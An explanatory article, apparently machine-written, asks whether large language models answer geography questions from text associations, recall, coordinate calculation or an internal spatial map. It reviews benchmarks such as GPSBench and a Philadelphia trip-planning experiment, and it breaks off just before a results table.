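# Do large language models reason about geography from text associations or from a spatial representation, and how can one test the difference?

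## The question, and four ways a model can get a distance right

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them every day for geography, such as finding the distance between two towns or ordering the stops on a holiday. The answers are often good, but it is less clear how the models produce them, because a model can learn all its geography from written words. Some researchers think the models learn little more than which place names go together in text. Others think that training creates something like a map inside the network.

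The question "How far is Paris from Berlin?" shows why it is hard to tell whether a model uses text associations or a spatial representation. The straight-line distance is about 880 kilometres, and a model can arrive at that figure in four ways.

The model may have memorized the distance. Encyclopedias and travel sites print distances, and a model can reproduce one that appears often enough in its training text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares such answers to a look-up table and points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. Similarly, stored distances don't help with two villages if nobody has published the distance between them.

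A model may also estimate the distance from text associations. "Paris" and "Berlin" appear in the same articles, near words like "capital", "European" and "summit". Places whose names appear in such similar contexts are usually a short flight apart, whereas "Paris" and "Brisbane" have much less context in common. From this, a model can estimate "around 1,000 kilometres" even if that distance never appeared in its training text. The estimate will be decent for famous cities but poor for places that few people write about.

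A model can also calculate the distance from coordinates. Paris lies at 48.86° north and 2.35° east, Berlin at 52.52° north and 13.40° east. The latitudes differ by 3.66 degrees, which at 111.2 kilometres per degree makes 407 kilometres. The longitudes differ by 11.05 degrees. A degree of longitude gets shorter towards the poles and is about 70.4 kilometres long at the latitude midway between the two cities, so the east-west gap is 778 kilometres. By Pythagoras, the distance is √(407² + 778²), or 878 kilometres. This method treats the Earth's surface between the cities as flat, which adds little error at this range.

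Lastly, the model may hold a spatial representation, meaning internal states whose arrangement matches that of the places, and get its answer from it. The same representation would also let the model work out the direction from Paris to Berlin, tell whether Frankfurt lies roughly between them, and handle pairs of towns that no sentence has mentioned together.

Much of the debate considers only two possibilities. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2024 decoded the coordinates of places from a model's internal states, asked whether language models learn a heap of superficial statistics or something more coherent that reflects the real world. Calculating a distance from coordinates fits neither description. If nobody ever wrote down the distance between two farmhouses, a model that works it out from their coordinates is not recalling it. The model doesn't need an internal map of Europe either,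 since the same arithmetic works on two invented points. So even if a model's distances are too accurate for recall, that doesn't show it has a map, because it may have calculated them.

The word "text" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the source of the information or to its form inside the network. A text-only model that has an internal map still learned it from text. A model can also combine the four ways. It can recall two pairs of coordinates as stored facts and calculate the distance between them, or it can get a rough figure from associations and refine it with a partly remembered number.

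Yetman argues that good answers alone cannot tell these apart, using the example of a driver called Maha. She is on her usual way home when her partner rings and asks her to fetch the children from school, which she has never done from where she is now. She succeeds. She may have had a map, on paper or in her head, but she could also have tried every street until she found the school, or followed a habit such as "take every right turn" that happens to work there. Had she failed, that would not prove that she lacked a map, because the map could have been slightly wrong or the roads closed. Varied and clever questions can make some explanations much less likely, but at some point one has to look at how the answer is produced.

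### Hidden states and static word embeddings

A language model splits its input into words or pieces of words and gives each one a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, taking into account the words that came before. The list for a word at a given layer is called the word's hidden state, so "Paris" has a different hidden state after "the Eiffel Tower in" than after "a cattle ranch near". In Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 and that researchers in this area often use, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

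A hidden state of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. These points can be close together or far apart, so one can ask whether the points for Paris, Berlin and Lisbon are arranged roughly like the cities themselves.

A static word embedding is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed once from the words that tend to occur near it. GloVe, a widely used set from 2014, has 300 numbers per word. No network processes the sentence, so the list cannot change with the context. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) gives the example of "sharp", which has the same embedding in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, likewise share one list. A name of several words gets the average of its words' lists.

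This crudeness makes static embeddings useful. Anything they can do can be done with fixed word associations alone, so their performance sets a floor, as Barenholtz calls it, for what text association can achieve. Language models learn from far more text and take context into account, so their associations should be richer than GloVe's. Beating static embeddings on a geographical test is therefore not enough to show that a model has a spatial representation, since it may only have better associations.

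### What would count as a spatial representation

Philosophers have long argued about what makes something inside a head a map of something outside it. In 1931, Frank Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer. Recent work uses the term structural representation, which Artiga (2026) defines roughly as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between internal items and some domain to accomplish a task. The definition requires both that the correspondence exist and that the mechanism use it.

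The match condition concerns relations. Suppose each internal state *v* goes with a place *f(v)*. Take some relation V between internal states, such as "close together in the model's space", and some relation H between places, such as "close together on the ground". The structures match if V holds between two states exactly when H holds between their two places. The state for Berlin should lie near the state for Prague and well away from the state for Lisbon. In practice the match comes in degrees. The two relations can also be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the standard biological case, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire together. Firing together thus corresponds to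 nearness between spots, wherever the cells sit in the brain.

A match alone proves very little, because matches are easy to find. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea: neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and one could pair them with objects in the room so that the order of their hues matched some order among the objects. Nobody would conclude that the hues represent the room, since nothing in the brain responds to them. This is the reason for the use condition, which Williams divides into two questions. The first is whether later processing in the system depends on the internal relation. The second is whether, if so, the system succeeds at its task because that relation matches the outside one. For the rat, the answer to both seems to be yes. In several models of route planning, the place-cell network runs through sequences of locations while the rat is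 still, and uses the cells' tendency to fire together to pick out a short path.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make the use condition testable. If a traveller finds the way because a paper map resembles the territory, then damaging the resemblance should make the traveller do worse, and improving it should make the traveller do better. They add that this holds only within limits, since a map that copied every pebble would be too cumbersome to use. For a language model, the equivalent test would be an intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state. If the model gets its distances from the arrangement of its hidden states, then moving the state for Berlin to where the state for Warsaw lies should raise its answer for Paris to Berlin from 880 kilometres to about 1,370, the distance from Paris to Warsaw.

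Yetman disagrees with part of this. He argues that a representation must make behaviour robust, meaning that it holds up under small changes of circumstance, but need not make it successful. A driver who always holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but it would be odd to deny that this driver has a map. Yetman's version seems better suited to language models, because a model could have a fairly accurate layout of Europe and still be bad at converting it into kilometres. Its errors would then follow a pattern, which would be evidence of the layout.

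Artiga doubts that the notion of structural representation, on any reading, can play the theoretical role recent authors give it. That is a serious worry for a general theory of the mind. It matters less for designing experiments, where the two conditions are useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

### Doubts about language models

A model that passes a test for matching might still be matching text rather than geography. Williams argues that the way people use place names in text itself resembles the layout of the world, so a model could produce its answers from internal states that mirror the text and resemble real geography only as a side effect. Comparing hidden states with an atlas will not reveal that the model relies on text association.

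Williams suggests testing cases where the real relations and the word statistics disagree. Canberra and Abuja are capitals, but people probably write "Australia" more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". One could adjust a model's internal states to fit either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and see which change helps the model more.

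Most experimenters pass over the question of what counts as helping, but Williams addresses it. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. For a model trained only to predict the next word, being right about what people write is what matters. Most chatbots have also been trained on human ratings of their answers, and because raters care whether an answer is true, being right about Poland starts to matter. Williams concludes that a model trained only on text could in principle represent the real world, and that the evidence so far is suggestive but not decisive.

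Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, are more sceptical. They separate instrumental knowledge, the ability to perform tasks well, from worldly knowledge, which draws on an internal model that preserves the structure of real things. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It gave the sensible answer, the ball on the box, in all ten tries. When they asked the same question using the words "sphere" and "cube", GPT-4 answered in eight of ten tries that the cube on the sphere was easier. Yildirim and Paul suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common wordings and goes wrong for rarer ones. A geographical counterpart would be a model that gave a different distance when the question used a city's older name.

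They also looked at the evidence for internal models and found it thin. The clearest case was a small network trained on more than a million games of Othello, which has a board of only 64 squares. For natural language, they pointed to work by Abdou and colleagues on colour words, where the correlation between a model's internal similarities and the real similarities of colours was only about 0.2. They expected most language models to acquire limited or partial worldly knowledge. They wrote this in September 2023, about models far weaker than today's, and predicted that the correspondence between models' representations and the world would grow with better training. Their caution suggests allowing for halfway cases, such as a model whose layout is good for Western Europe and vague for Central Asia.

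### Landmark, route and survey knowledge

Psychologists drew a similar distinction when studying how people learn their way around a town. In 1975 Alexander Siegel and Sheldon White proposed that people do this in three stages. They first acquire landmark knowledge, the ability to recognise distinctive things along the way. They then acquire route knowledge, the order of the turns, such as left at the gas station and then right at the bakery. Finally, they acquire survey knowledge, an overall layout that does not depend on where they are standing. Survey knowledge lets a person find a shortcut, or get round a closed road by streets they have never walked.

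A model that connects Paris with the Eiffel Tower and Berlin with the Brandenburg Gate has something like landmark knowledge. If it can reproduce the train journey from Paris through Cologne to Berlin, it has something like route knowledge, but it may fail to find a detour when the line closes and no text describes one. Survey knowledge is the human counterpart of a spatial representation. The scheme doesn't include calculation from coordinates, because people don't usually find their way like that.

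The idea of fixed stages has not held up well. Kim and Bock (2020), in *Acquisition of landmark, route, and survey knowledge in a wayfinding task*, suspected that earlier experiments were too easy to settle the matter, so they built a harder one. Sixty young adults walked on a treadmill through a virtual city ten times, along three routes with nine landmarks and 30 intersections in all. After each round they took tests of landmark, route and survey knowledge. For survey knowledge, they drew lines from one destination towards the others, and Kim and Bock measured how many degrees the lines were off. Survey scores started lower than landmark scores, but all three kinds of knowledge grew from the first round onwards, and their scores became more closely correlated over the ten rounds. If the same is true of language models, we can infer little from finding one kind of knowledge in a model about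 whether it lacks the others, so each kind needs its own test.

### Cities from newspapers

Researchers suspected that text alone contains a good deal of geography before large language models existed. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) investigated whether ordinary news could be used to place 50 large American cities on a map. They sampled three to five million words from each of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, mostly from the mid-1990s. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together."

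Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often each word occurs in each paragraph, which for the New York Times gave a table of 53,263 words by 35,299 paragraphs. They used latent semantic analysis to compress the table until each word had a list of 300 numbers, in effect a static word embedding. The compression matters because Memphis and Nashville might never share a paragraph in a sample of this size, even though they appear among similar words. The researchers then computed the similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling to place the 50 cities on a plane, with similar cities close together. They compared these positions with the cities' real coordinates.

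The resemblance was real but rough. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the layout from the Wall Street Journal scored 0.53, the one from the Los Angeles Times 0.43 and the one from the New York Times 0.28. News stories often open with a city and its state, which alone might have pulled cities in the same state together. So Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the exercise on a trillion words of general text, counting only city names within four or five words of each other, and got 0.32. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the same cities on a blank sheet. The students scored 0.56 on latitude and longitude combined, not significantly better than the newspapers, though they were clearly better on latitude alone and mostly better on longitude alone.

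Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledge that similarities fix only how the cities lie relative to each other, so the map could be upside down or a mirror image, with north and south exchanged, and one could not tell from the text. The researchers also drew the map themselves, and the experiment has no learner that uses the layout. In terms of the two conditions, there is a partial match but no use. A later paper, *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022), draws the stronger conclusion that a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

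Why should text have this property? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical account. Let P(i) be the probability of meeting the word i in text, and P(i, j) the probability of meeting i and j close together. They assume that

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(d),

where d is the distance between the two things that the words name and C is some function of that distance. If C falls as d grows, then nearby places share sentences more often than their individual fame would predict, and distant places less often. From this assumption they prove that models which learn nothing except which words occur together will end up with embeddings from which one can read off position. They find the pattern in text for months and for historical years, and treat geography as the case with two dimensions.

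In one of their experiments, they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle. Many other words vary with the season, and these carry enough information to restore the order. Something similar probably holds for places. If one removed every sentence that mentions both Paris and Berlin, their nearness would still show in thousands of other words that each city shares with its neighbours. Text association is therefore a much stronger alternative to the spatial explanation than a list of famous city pairs would be.

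### What each way predicts

Accuracy on ordinary questions does not separate the four ways, so a test has to interfere with something that one way needs and another does not. An experimenter can replace "Paris" and "Berlin" with "City A" and "City B" and supply only their coordinates, so that nothing the model has read about the cities can help. The experimenter can also keep the real names and withhold the coordinates, or add a false spatial hint, such as that Berlin is close to Lisbon. The table shows what should happen if a model relied on only one way, which real models seldom do.

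| Way of answering | Names masked, coordinates given | Real names, coordinates withheld | False hint that Berlin lies close to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | Fails, as no published distance goes with "City A" | No change | No change, unless the model defers to the prompt |
| Text association | Fails, as a neutral label has no familiar company | No change | Berlin to Lisbon shrinks; Paris to Berlin hardly moves |
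| Calculation from coordinates | No change | Works only where the model can recall the coordinates | No change, unless the hint includes false coordinates; then the error is exactly what they imply |
| Spatial representation | Works only if the model can lay out new points from the coordinates | No change, even for pairs that nobody has written about | Either no change, or Berlin moves as a whole and its distances to Paris, Warsaw and Rome all shift to fit |

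## Scoring distance and direction questions, and separating recall from calculation

The obvious first test is to ask a model for distances and see how far off it is. An examiner needs the true distances for this, and usually gets them from the haversine formula, which gives the shortest path over the surface of a sphere. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂:

d = 2R · arcsin √[ sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) ]

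R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. The first term under the root covers the north-south gap, and the second covers the east-west gap. The two cosines account for degrees of longitude getting shorter towards the poles.

Paris lies at 48.86° N, 2.35° E and Berlin at 52.52° N, 13.41° E. The latitudes differ by 3.66°, and sin²(1.83°) is 0.00102. The longitudes differ by 11.06°, and sin²(5.53°) is 0.00929. Multiplying that by the cosines of the two latitudes (0.658 × 0.608) gives 0.00372. The sum of 0.00102 and 0.00372 is 0.00474, its square root is 0.0688, and the arcsine of that is 0.0689 radians. Multiplying by twice the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres gives 878 kilometres, the same as the earlier flat calculation. The Earth is slightly flattened, but according to *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems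 that work out where they are from images, this changes the distance between any two points by less than 0.6%, which is at most about 5 kilometres between Paris and Berlin.

If a model recalls Berlin's longitude as 14.41°, one degree too far east, but makes no other mistake, the second term grows to 0.00442 and the answer is 940 kilometres, about 7% too long. The size of the error also depends on the direction of the other city. Copenhagen lies almost due north of Berlin, so the same wrong longitude only increases that distance from 356 to 371 kilometres.

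A simple check is to ask a model for the coordinates and the distance separately. If it puts Berlin at 14.41° and gives the distance as 940 kilometres, it probably calculated the distance. If it gives 878 kilometres with the same coordinates, the distance most likely came from a stored fact. The check needs repeating because recalled coordinates vary between tries. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o gave the coordinates of St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck 100 times, to six decimal places. Averaging removes the random part of the errors but not the systematic part.

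### GPSBench

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, February 2026) is the largest attempt to score recall and calculation separately without tools. It tests 14 models on 57,800 questions in 17 tasks, drawing on 18,196 places from GeoNames, a public database of place names. Nine of the tasks are pure coordinate operations, such as finding the distance or bearing between two given points. The other eight need knowledge of places, such as naming the city at given coordinates or judging which of four cities is closest to a fifth. The models could write out their working, but the researchers turned extended reasoning down or off where they could.

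The table shows six tasks for five of the models, with the average over all 14. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Distance, coordinates given | Bearing, coordinates given | Point part-way along a route | Area of a polygon | Compass direction, names only | Naming the city at given coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 71.4 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 2.5 or 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 23.0 |
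| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of 14 | 90.6 | 77.6 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 51.8 | 7.3 |

Two of the paper's tables give different scores for GPT-5.1 on naming cities, apparently because one of them swaps the rows for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best result either way, at 23.0%.

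GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on distance questions, almost certainly by calculating the answers rather than recalling them. A typical question asks for the distance from Djenné in Mali to Parbhani in India, which is 8,610.5 kilometres, and probably nobody has published that number. Text association would give "several thousand kilometres" at best. Truong and colleagues describe two ways of marking numerical answers, by average percentage error and by a tolerance of 5%, and GPT-5.1's answers must have been very close to the correct distances whichever was used.

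The distance prompts also name the two cities, so the "pure" track still leaves room for recall. This probably makes little difference for pairs like Djenné and Parbhani, but it would matter more for a weaker model that partly remembers the distance between a famous pair of cities.

Scores on the harder calculations depend heavily on how strict the marking is. The tolerance for finding a point along a route is 0.01 degrees, or about one kilometre. GPT-4.1 was marked wrong for missing the halfway point of a roughly 4,200-kilometre line from Chicago to Venezuela by about 8 kilometres. The zeros for area are more deserved. Asked for the area of a polygon in Australia, GPT-4.1 named the right formula, wrote that an "approximate calculation yields" 2,200,000 square kilometres, and was almost six times too high. Scoring only the final number doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong formula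 or miscalculated.

GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on bearings but only 70.7% on the compass questions, where it had to choose between north, south, east and west for two given points. One printed example suggests that the answer key explains part of the gap. For a route from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal, the key gives "West", but by the paper's own bearing formula the route starts at about 321 degrees, which is closer to north. The key seems to follow whichever coordinate differs by more degrees, so some answers marked wrong are probably correct.

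The models did badly when given coordinates and asked to name the city, the reverse of recalling a city's coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 96.5% of points, the right province for 72.9% and the right city for 23.0%. Wrong answers were often larger towns nearby. Given the coordinates of Villanueva in Colombia, GPT-4.1 answered Maicao, which is 50 kilometres away. The scoring gives no credit for that answer, although it is much better than a random guess.

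Supplying coordinates can also change how a model answers direction questions. GPT-4.1 tended to put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, presumably because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is nearly two degrees further north. On ten similarly misleading questions, the model got seven right from names alone and all ten when the prompt included coordinates. It got eight other trick questions wrong with or without coordinates, so supplying them doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well.

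When Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on their own questions, its score on polygon area rose from 0.0% to 25.9%, while its score on telling apart cities with the same name fell from 99.7% to 82.6%. They conclude that calculating with coordinates and knowing places are two distinct abilities. That seems broadly right, although the model's score on bearings, which also require calculation, fell from 90.5% to 78.2%.

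### Does the noise test rule out memorization?

Truong and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized pairs of coordinates and names. They randomly shifted the coordinates in the city-naming task, by typical amounts from 10 metres to 1 kilometre, and accuracy barely changed. The models named the correct city 7.4% of the time without shifts and 7.0% with typical shifts of 1 kilometre. For countries, the figures were 80.7% and 81.0%. The researchers argue that a model relying on memorized pairs would have lost accuracy, so the models must have a more general understanding of geography.

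This only follows for memory that needs the exact digits, which does exist. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models on Airbnb descriptions from Los Angeles and London, each tied to a location. Coordinates written as text worked best for locations in the training data, since an exact coordinate can serve as a label for its description. For regions left out of training, a continuous encoding of position worked better. Adding noise to the coordinates should hurt a model that uses them as labels.

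But a model could also remember that Paris is at about 48.86, 2.35 and answer with the remembered city closest to the given point. Moving the point a kilometre north only changes 48.86 to 48.87, which is still far closer to Paris than to any other large city, so the answer stays the same. The noise test therefore can't rule out recall plus a simple comparison. Since the models' mistakes are often tens of kilometres, a kilometre of noise is too small to tell us much about any of the explanations.

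The model also got only 7% of cities right, so even a large relative drop in accuracy would be hard to see, and each noise level used a different set of questions. Province accuracy rose by 5.5 points with 10 metres of noise, but moving a point that short a distance can't have caused the rise. A better test would move the same points by 50 or 200 kilometres and check whether the model switches to the right neighbouring town.

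Their second probe is more convincing. They gave the models a city's name and latitude and asked for the longitude, accepting errors up to 0.1 degrees. The models succeeded 8.3% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 12.4% of the time. The models have clearly not memorized GeoNames, but this does little to support the spatial explanation, because a model with a detailed internal map should also have been able to give the longitude. The remaining explanations are a coarse map and a memory that covers famous places well and small ones badly, and the probe can't distinguish between them.

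### Recalled locations against supplied ones

*Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) compared knowledge and reasoning more directly, using 1,000 places described in Wikipedia. In the knowledge test, a model got a place's name and country and had to give its location as a point or a box on the map. In the reasoning test, it got a description without the name, like "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", plus the coordinates of the places mentioned, and had to give the location as a box.

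All three models did much better when given coordinates than when drawing a box from a place's name. Qwen2.5-72B's average error dropped from 333 kilometres without coordinates to 36 with them, Llama 3.3-70B's from 222 to 83, and the much larger Llama 3.1-405B's from 264 to 92. Masis and O'Connor take this to mean that the models are better at reasoning over locations than at remembering them.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference. Averages like 333 kilometres may be high largely because of a few large errors where the model picked the wrong place. The reasoning test also makes small errors easy to achieve, because a place midway between two towns can't be far from either, so even a model that copied one of the supplied coordinates would often land close. The overlap between the predicted and true boxes, a stricter measure, improved much less, rising from 0.195 to 0.235 for the 405B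 model on a scale from 0 to 1.

Masis and O'Connor also ran the models on the descriptions without any coordinates, so the models had to recall where the mentioned towns were. Llama 3.1-405B was then off by only 69 kilometres, compared with 92 when given the correct coordinates and 264 when given the place's name. Qwen2.5-72B was off by 115 kilometres, compared with 333 when given the name. The descriptions probably worked better than the names because they mention better-known neighbours. This makes it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning, because a model that fails to recall a village by name may still know roughly where it is. A single question about the village's coordinates would then underestimate what the model knows.

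### Where accuracy varies by region

If calculation and recall are separate, they should also vary differently across the world, because the formula is the same everywhere, while the amount of text varies by region. Truong and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The models named 14.7% of cities correctly in North America and 11.0% in Western Europe, but 3.8% in East Asia and 2.6% in South Asia. Distance scores ranged only from 74.6% in Oceania to 83.3% in the Middle East. Direction questions that gave only place names didn't fit the pattern. North America came second to last of ten regions on these, at 48.1%, even though models named its cities best, so recognising a place apparently doesn't mean knowing which way it lies from another.

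*MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 46,060 questions about 201 countries and territories. When the prompt included the necessary facts, all nine models tested still did better on high-income countries than on low-income ones, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. This might mean that familiarity with a region helps even with the calculation. But the facts supplied for high-income countries were also 1.4 times as long at the median, and Böckling and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects.

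### Scores in late 2026

In tests of the 2024 models, calculation was often the weak point. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Spatial Tasks*, found that GPT-4o solved 12.4% of simple route-planning questions when asked directly and 87.5% when prompted to work step by step. The model had the same knowledge both times, so the gain came from writing down its working. Newer models do this without prompting, and results from the second half of 2026 show that more thinking no longer helps everywhere. Thinking cannot supply a location that a model never learned, but in *GeoBenchLLM* (2026) it let small models catch up with ones of up to 120 billion parameters, especially on reasoning and application tasks.

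*LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests street-level knowledge with 70 main questions about West Lafayette, a university town in Indiana. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%, GPT-6 Sol 11.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 9.4% and GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight model, 3.1%. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score only to 4.3%. Compass directions were the only kind of question on which the models regularly got any answers right, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 40.0% and Luna 20.0%. There were only ten such questions, and guessing among eight directions would give 12.5%, so Luna's result is close to chance.

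These scores are far below GPT-5.1's 99.9%, but the tests work at very different scales. LimoBench counts a location as correct only if it is within 50 metres. A model that misplaces a pharmacy by 3 kilometres fails, whereas the same error in Berlin's position would change its distance to Paris by at most 0.3%. LimoBench's naming questions require the exact place or address, so their scores can't be compared with GPSBench's 23.0% for naming cities either.

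GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 99.3% when it had a set of map tools. The tools both look up the places and measure between them, so the increase doesn't show which step the model was failing at. Systems that put the distances in a model's prompt have the same problem. Böckling and colleagues added the help in steps. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, answered 18.5% of their questions correctly on its own, 49.1% with the relevant facts in the prompt, and 65.3% when it could also run Python code. On direction questions, the average over the nine models was 33.0% unaided and 85% with both facts and code.

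Böckling and colleagues conclude that computation is the bottleneck, which seems to contradict Masis and O'Connor. But supplying the facts raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 31 points, and adding code raised it by only another 16. Computation is the bottleneck for the errors that remain once the model has the facts, and many of those have little to do with distance or direction as most people understand them. The worst results were on codes for the cells of global grid systems (11%) and on questions like how many people live within a certain radius.

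Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% on 109 questions from the same material, with the facts supplied and code allowed. The best of the nine other models scored 64.2% on those questions when it could think at length. Claude Fable 5.1 solved every question that at least four of the other models had solved, and a quarter of the questions that none of them had solved. The sample leaned towards hard questions, so Claude Fable 5.1 would probably score higher on the whole benchmark.

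### What a high score leaves undecided

When a question supplies the coordinates and the towns are obscure, calculation is by far the most likely explanation for a high score. The model could in principle also score well by placing the two points in an internal spatial representation and measuring between them, but that representation would have to be extremely precise.

Names-only questions are the kind people ask in practice. A high score on them rules out much less, because a model could answer questions about famous cities in any of the four ways. Even text association gets a good share of direction questions right, because a Canadian city is usually north of an American one.

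Low scores are ambiguous too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 23.0% for cities and 96.5% for countries could reflect an imprecise map of the world, a list of well-known places with rough coordinates, or a learned link between certain digits and certain countries. A model that can calculate from given coordinates also doesn't necessarily do so when it has only the names. GPT-5.1 can work out the distance from Djenné to Parbhani when given their coordinates, but may still answer the question about Paris and Berlin from memory.

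## Giving the model clusters of nearby places in text: the trip-planning experiment

A traveller who wants to see a dozen sights in three days has to weigh many distances at once, so that neighbouring sights fall on the same day and the route within each day avoids doubling back. Nobody has published the best plan for an arbitrary list of sights, so stored facts help little, which makes trip planning an attractive test of spatial reasoning. In *ItinBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five language models plan trips to Philadelphia. In two of the four tasks, they also gave the models a list of which places lie close together, and some models then planned much shorter routes. They concluded that the models had been working with words rather than with space. The experiment supports that conclusion less well than it first seems to.

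### What the models had to do

Wang and colleagues used data on 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions in Philadelphia from the review site Yelp. Each entry had a name, an address, a latitude and longitude, a price and a star rating. A language model condensed about 65,000 user reviews into further ratings, for example of a hotel's service or how much an attraction relates to history.

They also generated 500 travel requests. Each asks for a trip of two, three or four days and includes six to ten preferences, such as a moderate budget, history-oriented sights, French restaurants and a hotel in a good location. For every day, a model had to name a hotel, three meals and exactly four attractions, in the order of the visit. There were four versions of the task:

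- Task 1: The prompt contains the whole dataset and does not mention routes.
- Task 2: The data are the same, but the prompt also asks the model to optimize the routes and to find attractions that are close to each other for each day.
- Task 3: The prompt makes the same request about routes. It contains only the places that fit the traveller's preferences, and it lists clusters of nearby places.
- Task 4: The model has to collect the matching places itself with search tools, and one more tool returns the clusters. The request about routes stays.

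The five models, all from 2024, were Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta), Mistral Large, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

### How a program makes the clusters

Wang and colleagues computed the clusters with k-means, a standard method for sorting points into groups. The user first decides on the number of groups, k, and the program puts k centres on the map, usually at random. It then repeats two steps. It assigns every place to the nearest centre, and it moves every centre to the average position of its places. After some rounds nothing changes any more. Neither step can increase the quantity

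W = Σⱼ Σᵢ |xᵢ − mⱼ|²

where mⱼ is the centre of cluster j, xᵢ is the position of a place in that cluster, and the sum runs over all places in all clusters. The groups therefore end up compact, although a different random start can produce somewhat different ones.

The number of clusters was the number of candidate sights and hotels divided by five, rounded down, so a request with 90 candidates would get 18 clusters. The average cluster has about five places, the same number a day needs (a hotel and four sights). Sizes vary, and in one published example the Philadelphia Zoo had a cluster to itself.

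The model receives the result as text. "Cluster_17" in that example contains the Please Touch Museum, a children's museum, and Shofuso, a Japanese house and garden nearby. The list contains no distances, and the cluster numbers are only labels, so cluster 17 may be next to cluster 8 and far from cluster 16. The list shows which places are close together but not where the clusters lie relative to each other.

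### Measuring a detour

Finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops is the travelling salesman problem. It is hard because the number of possible tours grows so fast with the number of stops. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) explains that n stops have (n − 1)!/2 different tours, since a tour's length doesn't depend on where it starts or which direction one travels. A hotel and four sights make five stops and only 12 tours, which one could check by hand.

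A trip of several days is harder because the planner also has to divide the sights between the days. There are 35 ways to split eight sights into two days of four, and each day has 12 possible orders. That makes 35 × 12 × 12 = 5,040 plans from one hotel. For 16 sights over four days, there are about 54 billion.

The usual measure of a route is its excess distance, which specialists call the optimality gap and which *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026) defines in the same way:

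excess distance = (length of the proposed route − length of the shortest route) ÷ length of the shortest route

A plan that covers 25 kilometres when 20 would be enough has an excess distance of 25%. Wang and colleagues calculate it for single days and for whole plans. For a single day, their program can only reorder the sights the model chose for that day to find a shorter route. For a whole plan, it can also move sights between days, so this score includes the extra distance caused by putting a sight on the wrong day.

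The program finds the best plan exactly by storing the best result for each subset of the sights and using those results to solve larger subsets. Every extra sight doubles the number of subsets, so the program can only handle trips up to a certain size. In Tasks 2 to 4, Gemini 1.5 Pro exceeded that limit by repeatedly listing about five sights a day instead of four, so it has no route scores for those tasks.

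Both versions of the score take the model's choice of sights as given, so a plan full of remote sights scores well if it visits them in a good order. A model can also make the problem easier by picking sights that fall into clear groups, which is roughly what the prompt asks for in Tasks 2 to 4.

The last measure, extra cluster jumps, compares the number of clusters a plan moves through with the number in the best grouping. A score of 100% means the plan moves through twice as many clusters as necessary.

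### The results

The table gives the excess distance over the whole plan, in percent.

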